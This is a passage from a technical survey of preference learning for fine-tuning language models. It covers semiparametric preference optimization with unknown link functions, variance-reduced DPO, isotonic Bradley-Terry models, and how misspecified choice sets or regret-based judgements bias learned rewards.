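Unlike voting rules and Nash learning, Kallus's Semiparametric Preference Optimization (SPO) keeps the single reward. It drops a smaller assumption, that the learner knows the link function, and requires only that a larger lead in reward never makes annotators less likely to choose a response. The same preference rates imply different relative sizes for reward gaps under different links, but Kallus proves that, under certain conditions, the comparisons themselves determine those relative sizes.

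### From a policy to a single index

Kallus starts from the goal of fine-tuning, which is to find the policy with the highest average reward whose average KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a budget. This policy has the exponential form given earlier, with $\tau$ set to the value that uses up the budget. Turning the formula around, as DPO does, shows that the reward gap between two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$ is $\tau$ times

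$$t(y_1, y_0) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}$$

If the true link is $\Phi$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_0) = \Phi(\tau\, t) = \Psi(t)$$

Since $\Phi$ is unknown, $\Psi$ is too, and the unknown $\tau$ becomes part of $\Psi$. The prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through the number $t$. Econometricians call this a single-index model and have studied it with unknown links since the 1980s. DPO is the special case in which $\Psi$ is assumed to be logistic.

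The argument assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, because the learner searches for the index by searching through policies. If it doesn't, choices still depend on a single index, but the learner can't represent it. Kallus expects each version of the method to then settle on its own closest fit, but has no proof that this fit gives a good policy.

Because the KL budget is fixed, the learner doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the KL budget is 0.2. The best policy gives them probabilities of 11.5%, 26.7% and 61.8%. If the learner infers rewards of 0, 2 and 4 instead, it must double $\tau$ to stay within the budget, which gives the same policy. If engineers fixed $\tau$ instead of the budget, the doubled rewards would raise the best response's probability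 to 82%.

### Why identification needs three responses

Leaving the link function unspecified creates a new ambiguity. If the learner looked at each pair separately, it could transform the reward gaps by any increasing function and change the link to compensate. The gaps must add up across pairs, which prevents this, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

In the earlier example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and 10% of labels are flipped. Each response beats the one below it 68.5% of the time, and the best beats the worst 80.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit this pattern, but a model with a free link can. The two neighbouring gaps must be equal because their percentages are equal, so the outer gap is twice as large. The link therefore passes through 68.5% at a reward gap of one unit and 80.5% at a gap of two.

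More triples extend the curve. If two steps of 80.5% together produce 88.6%, then 88.6% corresponds to a gap of four units. The learner correctly infers that this gap is four times the smallest one, without knowing that anyone flipped the labels. The Bradley-Terry learner inferred a ratio of 2.6.

Kallus's proof generalises this. If two indices explain the same choices, one must be a non-decreasing function $m$ of the other. Gaps add up in both indices, so $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$. This is Cauchy's functional equation, whose only non-decreasing solutions are straight lines through zero. The data therefore determine the gaps up to scale, and the KL budget makes the scale irrelevant.

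The theorem requires triples varied enough that small gaps occur alongside gaps of every other size. All three pairs in a triple must have some chance of appearing in the data, but annotators don't have to label all three. In many datasets, annotators compare only two responses per prompt, so the learner can connect the pairs only through patterns that the network shares across prompts.

### Three ways to fit the policy

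Kallus proposes three learners. The first, PSPO, fits a link alongside the policy. For each candidate policy, it sorts the comparisons by their index and uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the labels. If four equal groups, in that order, have win rates of 55%, 70%, 62% and 90%, the curve can't fall from 70% to 62%, so the method assigns both groups their average, 66%. PSPO then adjusts the policy and fits the curve again.

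OSPO, the second learner, estimates the win rate at each value of the index by ordinary regression and inserts the estimate into the likelihood. At the true index this estimate approaches the true link, but at other candidate indices it may not even be increasing. Kallus constructs the objective so that regression errors have only a second-order effect on the policy, a property called orthogonality. Roughly, a regression error of 0.1 contributes an error of about 0.01. The objective has the same value for a reward and its negative, because the regression can fit a falling curve as easily as a rising one. A separate check therefore has to confirm that a higher index goes with more wins, or the policy could learn to favor the worst responses.

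The third, RSPO, never estimates the link. It favours policies whose index is higher in a comparison that the second response won than in one that the second response lost. Ranking pairs against each other in this way tests the index at many different levels, so the method can recover the relative sizes of the gaps, whereas ranking the two responses within a pair tests only whether the index is above or below zero.

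Counting correctly ordered pairs of pairs gives an objective that gradient methods can't optimise, so the practical version of RSPO uses a smooth logistic loss. If $s_i$ is the preferred response's lead in comparison $i$, as the policy's log ratios measure it, DPO minimises the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ and this version minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i + s_j)}\big)$$

| Learner | What it does about the link | Guarantee for a rich class of policies | Main difficulty |
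|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Fits the best non-decreasing curve | Reaches the optimal policy eventually, with no known speed | The objective is rough and hard to optimise |
| OSPO | Estimates win rates by regression | Error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ | The regression has to keep up as the policy changes |
| RSPO | Avoids estimating it | Error shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$ | The theorem doesn't cover the logistic version |

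Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and the rates omit logarithmic factors. They apply to policy classes at one level of complexity, which Kallus uses to compare the methods. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and about 4,000 times as many for RSPO. For simpler policy classes, both bounds shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so RSPO may do much better in practice than its bound suggests.

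### Tests with a known reward

Kallus tested the learners on simulated choices, using a link that one number, $s$, moves away from the logistic curve:

$$P = \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big)$$

where $u$ is the reward gap. It is as if a coin flip gave one of the two responses a bonus of $s$ before the annotator chose. At $s = 0$ the link is logistic, and a gap of 1 produces a 98% preference. At $s = 1.5$ the same gap produces only 56%, while a gap of 2 produces 94%. Annotators are then close to guessing on small gaps and close to certain on large ones, a pattern that no logistic curve can imitate.

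In the first experiment, a small neural network chose among 10 actions after training on 1,000 comparisons. Kallus varied $s$ from 0 to 1.5, repeated the experiment 1,000 times and compared average rewards at a KL budget of 0.2. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As $s$ grew, rewards fell for both DPO and RSPO, whose logistic loss protected it only against mild misspecification. PSPO's reward was lower than OSPO's but stayed roughly level. OSPO did best at every value of $s$, including 0, so its more flexible link did not reduce its reward in this setting.

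The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored them. Kallus simulated the annotators' choices by treating these scores as the true rewards. The methods again performed similarly under a logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the link moved further from logistic. But the new methods ranked differently than in the first experiment. PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results, and RSPO was the most stable, although its logistic version has no guarantee of its own.

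Kallus describes this test as small and advises reading it qualitatively. Each run updated the model only 25 times, using 16 comparisons per update. The evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set as the training data, and the results were averaged over four repetitions. Using a reward model as the truth lets the test measure the effect of the link exactly, but it also guarantees that a single reward and a single link produced every choice. The experiment therefore can't show whether real annotators' choices depart from the logistic curve in a way that a free link would correct.

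### Learning the link from sports results

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, applies the same idea to ordinary scores instead of policies. The method first fits the Bradley-Terry model, then alternates between replacing the current curve, initially logistic, with the best-fitting non-decreasing one and refitting the scores. It assumes that each player has one score and that a single symmetric curve turns score differences into chances of winning. Training error never rises from one step to the next. But once the curve is no longer logistic, refitting the scores is generally not a convex problem, so the method may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

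Yamasaki simulated tournaments in which the true link was the cumulative Cauchy distribution, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve. Kendall's tau measured ranking accuracy, with 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. With 25 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of pairs available for training, tau on the remaining pairs rose from about 0.78 to 0.80. With one match per pair, it rose from about 0.35 to 0.37.

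These gains are small, and not all of them come from correcting the link. Yamasaki attributes the improvement in predictions when data were scarce to less overfitting. Prediction error was usually lowest after a single update of the curve, before any refitting of the scores. The players are then still in their Bradley-Terry order, except that a flat stretch in the new curve can turn close pairs into ties. Further updates often made predictions worse, so Yamasaki used cross-validation to decide when to stop.

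Tests on real sports results showed a similar pattern. The method predicted results better for the 20 Premier League football teams and the 30 MLB baseball teams only when the training share was small. It helped over a wider range of training shares for 457 ATP tennis players, and it improved the rankings in most cases. None of these tests involved a language reward model, which must also generalise to responses that no one has compared.

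### Less scatter around the same wrong answer

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, accept that the comparison model is wrong and don't try to learn a better link. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), makes the estimate less noisy. It first trains a second, more flexible model to predict which of two responses annotators prefer. This auxiliary model doesn't have to use rewards at all. The main model then minimises

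$$L_{\text{labels}}(\theta) \;-\; L_{\text{aux}}(\theta;\ \text{same pairs}) \;+\; L_{\text{aux}}(\theta;\ \text{new pairs})$$

The first term is the usual loss. The other two use the auxiliary model's predictions as labels, one on the pairs that annotators saw and the other on new pairs from the reference policy. If the engineers know which policy produced the original responses, the last two terms cancel on average. They still reduce noise, because new pairs are easy to generate and the method can average over many of them.

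Ye and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the expected loss of reward is roughly

$$R(\bar\theta) + \text{a term proportional to the variance of the estimate}$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the pseudo-true value, the closest fit within the wrong model. VRPO reduces only the second term. The first is the same as for the ordinary method and remains however much data the engineers collect. If the comparison model and the reward model are both correct, VRPO has no advantage in large samples.

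VRPO's measured gains are much larger than those from learning the link. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, a GPT model acting as judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled their words. Against Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, VRPO won 53% to 64% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of more general instructions, its responses beat those of the model before preference training 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% for Dr. DPO and 84.1% for DPO. Adjusting for response length narrowed VRPO's lead over Dr. DPO from 2.9 percentage points to 0.8.

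VRPO's hinge loss doesn't explain its advantage over DPO, because DPO did worse with a hinge loss than with its standard logistic loss. The policy that produced the responses is a possible confounder. Ye and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning a model on the dataset, and if the match was imperfect, the new pairs changed the target as well as reducing the noise. On a summarisation dataset where they knew the match was poor, VRPO still beat DPO, but by a smaller margin.

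### Changing the annotators instead

Engineers can also keep the model and change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this with two models of how people compare short pieces of behaviour. In the partial return model, people compare the total reward earned in each piece, while in the regret model they compare how far each piece falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose one player starts next to a treasure and wanders away, while another starts far off and walks straight toward it, and neither reaches it. The partial return model rates them equally, but the regret model favours the second.

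In the training experiment, participants learned one of the two models and then compared behaviour in a gridworld. Their choices fitted that model better than the choices in a control dataset did (p < 0.01). This is good evidence that training changed people's choices, but a p-value doesn't indicate the size of the change.

This approach can correct a kind of error that a free link can't. If annotators judge by regret but the learner adds up rewards, the learner computes the wrong gap, and no link applied to that gap will reproduce their choices. In the treasure example, the learner would compute a gap of zero and predict an even split with any symmetric link.

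Training annotators risks changing what they express as well as how consistently they express it. Selecting annotators carries the same risk. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's criteria for choosing annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, counted against candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Such a rule screens out careful people with different values as well as careless people. The remaining choices may fit a single reward better simply because they come from a narrower group.

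### What a free link cannot absorb

SPO and the isotonic model still assume that only the reward gap matters and that one curve applies to every prompt and every person. Suppose annotators are consistent about jokes, with $\beta = 2$, and much less consistent about medical answers, with $\beta = 0.5$. A reward gap of 1 then produces an 88% preference between two jokes and a 62% preference between two medical answers. The learner can fit both perfectly with one link by making every gap between jokes four times as large as the equivalent gap between medical answers. More data can't reveal the mistake, because the wrong reward gives the correct probability for every choice. A policy trained on this reward, or trained directly with DPO, would use too much of its KL budget on jokes and too little on medicine.

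Kallus considers letting the link differ from pair to pair, as long as the better response always wins more than half the time. Every index with the right signs then fits the data equally well. Unless the index is very simple, such as a weighted sum of features, the learner can generally recover only which response in each pair is better. This may still be enough to improve a policy gradually. Kallus cites Zhang and Ying (2025), who handle unknown links in longer decision problems by using batches of comparisons to find the direction of improvement.

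Disagreement among annotators can rule out every single-index model. In the earlier example with a 60/40 split over A, B and C, B beats C 100% of the time, and A beats both B and C 60% of the time. Since A usually beats B, A must have the higher reward, so its lead over C must be larger than B's. With any non-decreasing link, A would then beat C at least as often as B does, but it beats C less often. A learned link can account for differences between people only if those differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every pair, and most hidden context doesn't act that way.

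In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) avoid both assumptions by doing without an underlying reward. They estimate preference probabilities with any machine-learning method, then calculate a chosen summary, such as each model's average win rate, with valid confidence intervals. Cycles and disagreement don't invalidate the summary. But the method ranks a fixed list of language models for a leaderboard, whereas fine-tuning needs a score for responses that don't exist yet.

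Very strong preferences also remain a problem. The error bounds for OSPO and RSPO require the link function to keep rising over the whole range of reward gaps, but it is almost flat where preferences are nearly certain.

### The price of the extra freedom

DPO needs comparisons only to fit the policy, while SPO also needs them to determine the shape of the link, so it needs a rich set of triples. OSPO also needs some comparisons to check the sign. Setting the KL budget requires a sample of prompts but no extra labels, and it adds an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of prompts.

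Training also becomes more complicated. In the Qwen3 experiment, PSPO recalculated the index for the whole dataset and refitted its curve every 50 steps. OSPO kept up to 4,096 past comparisons in memory for its regression, and their index values became outdated as the policy changed. Kallus mixed 5% of a logistic curve into both to keep training stable, so both still partly relied on the assumption they were meant to remove. RSPO is simpler because it can reuse the same log ratios for every pair of comparisons in a batch.

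The last drawback arises when the model is in use, because the policy that meets the KL budget may not be the trained network. Kallus's practical solution blends the next-word scores of the trained model and the reference model, which requires running both for every word. The blend only approximates the intended policy, and works best when the two models are close.

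## Which options the person was really choosing between

Even with the correct link function, a learner can still infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong set of options. If that set includes an option the person never noticed, the learner treats it as one they considered and rejected.

Economists face the same problem when shoppers don't look at everything on the shelf. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) warns that the basic argument for inferring preferences from choices fails when researchers can't observe the choice sets.

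### A good option that people often miss

Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and people choose by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. People notice C only 30% of the time, perhaps because it comes at the end of a long menu, but the learner assumes they always notice it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices when people notice C (30% of the time) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
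| Choices when people miss C (70% of the time) | 73.1% | 26.9% | – |
| All choices | 58.5% | 21.5% | 20.0% |

From the bottom row, the learner infers that C's reward is $\ln(0.585/0.200)$, or 1.08, below A's, when it is really 1 above. The error affects only C, the option that people overlook. The learner still infers the correct gap of 1 between A and B, because people choose A over B in the same ratio whether or not they notice C.

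People would have to notice C about 63% of the time for the learner to rank it above A. Making C better would not change the ranking, because people can't choose C more often than they notice it, which is 30% of the time, and they choose A at least 51% of the time. However good C is, the learner places it at least 0.53 below A.

The same mistake matters much less if the overlooked option is bad. If C's reward were −2, the learner would place it 4.2 below A instead of 3, and would still rank all three correctly.

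These choices can't determine how often people notice C, even if the learner treats that rate as an unknown. Rewards of 1, 0 and 2 with C noticed 30% of the time produce the same shares as rewards of 1, 0 and −0.08 with C always noticed. To tell the two explanations apart, the learner needs other information, such as how the shares change when C moves to the top of the menu.

Wrong assumptions about which options buyers considered can change conclusions about real products. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimated what brands' market shares would be if every buyer considered every brand. Allowing for unobserved choice sets changed both the shares and the ranking of the brands, and in one market the top two brands swapped places.

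### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify choice-set errors by how the person's set of options overlaps with the set the learner assumes, and by which of them contains the best option, meaning the one with the highest true reward across both sets. They leave out cases in which the person chooses something outside the learner's set, because that choice would reveal the error.

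| Class | Who has the best option | The learner's set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Adds options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only the learner | Adds options | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only the learner | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a learner that only leaves options out can't have one that the person lacks.

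The regrets come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, with lava on some squares. The robot knows the goal is worth 2, but has to infer from a demonstration how the person values lava and each extra step. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets on each grid, using only routes that would be best under some possible reward. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set.

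Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's true choice set, so it is negative when the mistake happens to help. The median was zero in every class, because the mistake often didn't change the robot's route. The average for B3 is high because of a few very large regrets, the largest being 24.7. The highest regret was 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2.

A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and a theorem by Freedman and colleagues explains why. Suppose the person would demonstrate the same route from set X as from set Y. If the true set is X and the robot assumes Y, it loses some amount relative to a robot that assumes the correct set. If the true set is Y and the robot assumes X, the demonstration is the same but each robot now assumes the set the other assumed before, so the loss becomes an equal gain. When both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

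The theorem requires the person to pick the same option from every set they might have had, which is a very strong condition. The peanut shopper would have to buy the flashy packet even after noticing the better one, in which case overlooking the better one did no harm. The theorem also requires errors in both directions to be equally likely, but a designer who always assumes that people notice everything can err in only one direction.

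B3 is so dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. Suppose someone can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner's set contains that route and several shorter, cleaner ones, the learner concludes that the person prefers long routes through lava. This can't happen in the A classes, where the person's choice is the best option in both sets. In B2, the learner's set also includes everything the person rejected, which is worse than what they chose. Only in B3 can the learner's set leave out all the rejected options and include better ones.

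The peanut shopper is an exception to this argument. The error belongs to B2, but the shopper noticed only one packet and so rejected nothing. Their choice is therefore the worst in the learner's set, and the learner infers the opposite of the shopper's real preference.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that real people might have, though this test, like the others, used a simulated person. The person considered only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests the end of a task, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava. This misunderstanding produced a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

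### Too many options or too few

Designers will never know the true choice set exactly, so they have to decide which way to err. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The evidence that A2 helps is weak, though. Its mean regret was −0.04 over 24 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.49, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the main reason to assume a large set is to avoid B3.

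Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The user wants to keep the cup upright, but is so clumsy that at best they spill three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement concludes that the user wanted to spill it.

For example, suppose the possible spills are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the user can manage only the last two. The robot starts out undecided between two rewards, one equal to the fraction spilled and the other equal to minus that fraction, and assumes $\beta = 3$. If it knows what the user can do, a 75% spill makes it 68% confident that they want the cup upright. If it assumes that all five spills were possible, it becomes 82% confident that they want to spill. This is a B2 error, and the robot's set includes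 a worse spill, 100%. When the learner is choosing between two opposite rewards, a B2 error can be enough to make it believe the wrong one.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove their main results for a person who always picks the best option available to them. In the worst case, a robot that assumes the person had more options than they really did becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes they had fewer learns nothing. Learning nothing is safer, because the robot can still ask for help.

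The two recommendations apply to different situations. Suppose the person always picks their best option. If that option is also the best in the larger set, a learner that assumes the larger set will keep the true reward and may rule out more false ones, so the larger set is better. But if the larger set includes something better that the person couldn't do or didn't notice, the learner will rule out the true reward, so a smaller set is safer. The larger set therefore suits competent people who can see all their options, while a smaller one suits people with limited skill or attention.

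Each paper's experimental setup favours its own conclusion. Jonnavittula and Losey asked 10 students to teach a robot arm three tasks that they had made too hard to demonstrate properly. Their method compared each demonstration with noisier and simpler versions of itself, and recovered the intended rewards more accurately than a method that assumed every movement was possible. Freedman and colleagues drew their choice sets at random, so many of their simulated people could demonstrate the best route.

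The findings on confidence also differ. Jonnavittula and Losey find that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident, while in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it usually made the robot underconfident. Both can happen when people make mistakes. Suppose a learner with $\beta = 1$ is deciding between two possible rewards, X and Y. The person chooses an option worth 2 under X and 0 under Y, and rejects one worth 0 under X and 2 under Y, which makes the learner 88% confident in X. If the learner wrongly assumes the person also rejected a third option, worth 3 under X and 0 under Y, its confidence in X falls to 71%. If the third option is instead worth 0 under X and 3 under Y, the learner's confidence in X rises to 96%.

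### What economists found about adding and removing options

Economists have studied this problem for longer and with better data. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, explain why adding options is usually the more harmful mistake under the Boltzmann rule. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a person offered the whole assumed set would choose something from their true set. Then, for any option $c$ in the true set,

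$$P(c \mid \text{true set}) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{assumed set})}{\pi}$$

A learner that uses the assumed set leaves out the division by $\pi$. This has little effect if the added options are unattractive, because $\pi$ is then close to 1. In the example, $\pi$ is 0.335 when people miss C.

Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each chose ten times from up to five options. They set the true weight on the one feature that mattered to 2, then estimated it as if everyone always had all five options. When half the people were missing one option at random, the estimate was too low by 0.72. When only 10% of people were missing an option, but that option was their favourite, it was too low by 0.35 to 0.74, depending on how much they preferred it.

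Under the Boltzmann rule, leaving options out is harmless if the learner does it correctly. In the example with C, a learner that uses only the choices of A or B recovers the gap between them exactly, although it learns nothing about C. Researchers who don't know the true set can build a smaller one from each person's past purchases. In the simulations where a random option was missing, this kept the error to around 1%, compared with 11% to 36% for the full set.

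But a smaller set can also mislead. The learner must be equally likely to build the same set whichever of its members the person chose, or else correct for the difference. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) showed that Crawford and colleagues were wrong to write originally that any subset of the true set would do. Suppose a shopper buys chocolate bar 1 and then bar 2. The original method compared this sequence with every other sequence of the two bars, including bar 1 twice. But if the shopper had bought bar 1 twice, the method would have built a set containing only that sequence. Buying the same bar twice could therefore appear in the larger set only as a rejected option.

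In *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) accept the point and narrow the sets. They add that the flaw seemed to do little damage in their simulations. But in their data on real chocolate purchases, the choice of set mattered a great deal. The true average price coefficient is unknown, but their estimate was −1.74 when they assumed that shoppers considered every product and −0.60 when they limited each shopper's set to purchases from the previous year.

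Guevara's objection also seems to apply to Jonnavittula and Losey's method. Their robot compares each demonstration with simpler versions of that demonstration, and always assumes the user preferred the original. If the simpler versions usually spill more coffee, the robot will infer that the user dislikes spills, even if the user doesn't care. The study couldn't reveal this problem because the participants were all trying to complete tasks that the experimenters had set.

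### When people's tastes affect what they see

Even a learner that knows every choice set can go wrong if different people see different sets. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with an example about choosing pets. A quarter of people are cat people and the rest are dog people. Everyone picks their favourite animal three quarters of the time and the other one the rest of the time, and nobody picks a fish. Dog people have a fish among their options three quarters of the time, and cat people only a quarter of the time.

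Across the whole population, people would choose a dog 62.5% of the time with or without the fish. In the data, though, they choose a dog 50% of the time without the fish and 70% with it, because most of those who see the fish are dog people. The learner may conclude that offering the fish makes dogs more attractive. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual satisfies IIA.

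The problem disappears if the choice sets don't depend on who is choosing, or if everyone has the same preferences. Otherwise the learner needs more information about the people. It can weight each choice by one over the probability that such a person would see that set. This works if the learner has all the personal information that determined the sets and everyone had some chance of seeing each one. Alternatively, it can let the reward depend on personal characteristics, which works only if those characteristics capture people's tastes.

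Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in two standard datasets about travel in San Francisco. The datasets' creators had inferred each person's options from survey answers. For instance, they included walking only if the destination was less than four miles away. In the commuting data, the other options seemed to have a strong effect on people's choices. After Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

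They also reweighted hotel bookings from Expedia, and price became much less important. Their explanation is that the site already shows people hotels that suit them, so people pick the cheapest, which makes price look more important than it would in a random list. This is plausible, but they had no bookings from random lists to check it against.

### Two responses on a screen

Comparisons of language-model responses avoid much of this problem because the developer knows which two responses appeared on the screen and can assign pairs to annotators at random. But annotators don't always read both responses, and some kinds of feedback involve options that never appeared on the screen.

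Suppose an annotator skips the better of two responses 30% of the time and then chooses the other. If the better response's true reward is higher by 1, it should win 73% of the time, but it wins only 51%, and the learner infers a gap of 0.05. If the annotator skips it about a third of the time, the inferred gap disappears. Skipping both responses equally often does less damage, because it only shrinks the gap, as flipped labels do. Unequal skipping biases the learned rewards against the responses that are skipped more. For example, if annotators skip long answers more often than short ones, the learner will underrate long answers.

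An annotator who skims both responses may miss the difference between them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that this can produce the wrong ranking even when the better response in each pair wins most of the time. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only B's advantage over C is easy to see. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry learner ranks B first, because B wins the most comparisons overall.

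The paper found a small inconsistency of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. No single set of scores could explain the votes, even after allowing for random variation (p = 0.008). Differences in voters' tastes or between prompts could equally have caused this.

Response times might help to detect skimming. The paper also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. If annotators behave similarly, evenly split choices suggest a close pair when they are slow, and suggest that people didn't look carefully when they are fast. But judging angles is very different from reading two long answers, and reading time also depends on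 length.

### Feedback that involves other options

Some comparison tools let annotators reject both responses, which means comparing them with a standard that isn't on the screen. Survey economists face the same problem when they offer people imaginary products and a "no purchase" option. A respondent may turn down an imaginary holiday because they know of a better real one. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference surveys* finds that overlooking these real alternatives can noticeably bias estimates of how much people value the products. According to the paper, the problem is most likely when people can decline to buy.

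A learner can safely ignore "both are bad" votes if all annotators have the same standard and follow the Boltzmann rule, because by IIA the ratio between the probabilities of the other two choices stays the same. If standards differ, ignoring these votes can reverse the learned preference. Suppose half the annotators are experts who prefer A 90% of the time, and half are casual users who prefer B 70% of the time. If everyone has to choose, A wins 60% of the votes. If the experts reject both responses 80% of the time, the casual users never do, and the learner drops those votes, A wins 40% of the remaining votes, because most of them come from casual users.

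Feedback from ordinary use is harder to interpret, because the app usually shows one answer at a time. A user may accept an answer because they are satisfied or because they have no other tool and no time to try again, and may leave because they disliked the answer or already have what they need. The learner has to infer which alternatives the user had in mind. Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2023) find in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* that customers on online platforms usually consider only a small subset of the listings, and that models that allow for this do significantly better than standard ones.

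Personalised chatbots also create the confounding that Tomlinson and colleagues describe. If an app gives detailed answers mainly to people who like detail, their approval will make detail look more popular than it is. Developers can correct this more easily than most researchers because they control what the app shows. They can record how likely each user was to see each kind of answer, or choose some answers at random.

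The size of the assumed choice set also matters when learning from edits. Suppose a user corrects a wrong date in a draft and leaves a clumsy sentence alone. A learner that assumes the user could have written any text will infer that the user likes the clumsy sentence, just as the robot inferred that its user wanted to spill coffee. It is safer to assume that the user chose only between the draft and the edited version. Even then, the learner will always see the user choose the edited version, because the user wouldn't have made the edit otherwise. Maximum likelihood would push the gap between their estimated rewards towards infinity, so the learner needs some limit on its size.

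### Comparing responses with an imagined better one

An annotator may also judge a response against the best one they can imagine, as the regret model assumes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, developed that model for short clips of behaviour. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward earned in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

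where $V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could earn from that point on. The model then applies the logistic curve to the difference between two regrets.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which a car about to hit a wall has a higher total reward than one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, but the regret model predicts that people will prefer the second car. When they collected people's preferences in a gridworld, the regret model predicted them better than total reward did. It also led to policies that matched people's interests better.

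The regret model becomes the Bradley-Terry model when an annotator compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Both responses have the same starting point and nothing follows either one, so $V^*(\text{start})$ cancels. An annotator can therefore have a very high standard without distorting the learned reward gap, as long as they apply the same standard to both responses.

When users rate responses one at a time, a learner that treats the ratings as rewards can wrongly rank answers to different questions. Suppose the best possible answer has a reward of 10 for an easy question and 4 for a hard one. If a chatbot's answers to them have rewards of 7 and 4, their regrets are 3 and 0, so a user who judges by regret rates the second answer higher, and the learner wrongly ranks it above the first. This error shifts the reward of every answer to a given question by the same amount, so it would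 not change the fine-tuned policy if the reward model learned it perfectly. In practice, the model might instead associate the higher rating with some feature of the answer, such as its length.

The imagined standard can also depend on the response, which the regret model doesn't allow for. An annotator may compare a nearly correct proof with a perfect one, but a polite refusal only with a slightly better refusal. Suppose the proof has a reward of 3 and the perfect proof 8, while the refusal has a reward of 1 and the better refusal 2. An annotator who judges by the shortfalls, 5 for the proof and 1 for the refusal, chooses the refusal 98% of the time. One who compares the rewards directly chooses the proof 88% of the time.

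The original problem returns when annotators evaluate unfinished responses, such as individual steps of a solution, because they have to imagine how each one would continue. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards. Such a learner ends up with a measure of how far each action falls short of the best one, and mistakes it for the reward.

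*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns the regret model into a method for fine-tuning language models. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method won 36.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after an adjustment for length, compared with 23.9% for DPO and 34.7% for KTO, a method based on a different theory of human judgement. KTO did better than the regret method on several tests with a larger model. The training preferences were synthetic or came from pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so although the results show that the method can train better models than DPO, they don't measure what human annotators imagine when they compare responses.

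## Whether fine-tuning needs the size of rewards or only their order

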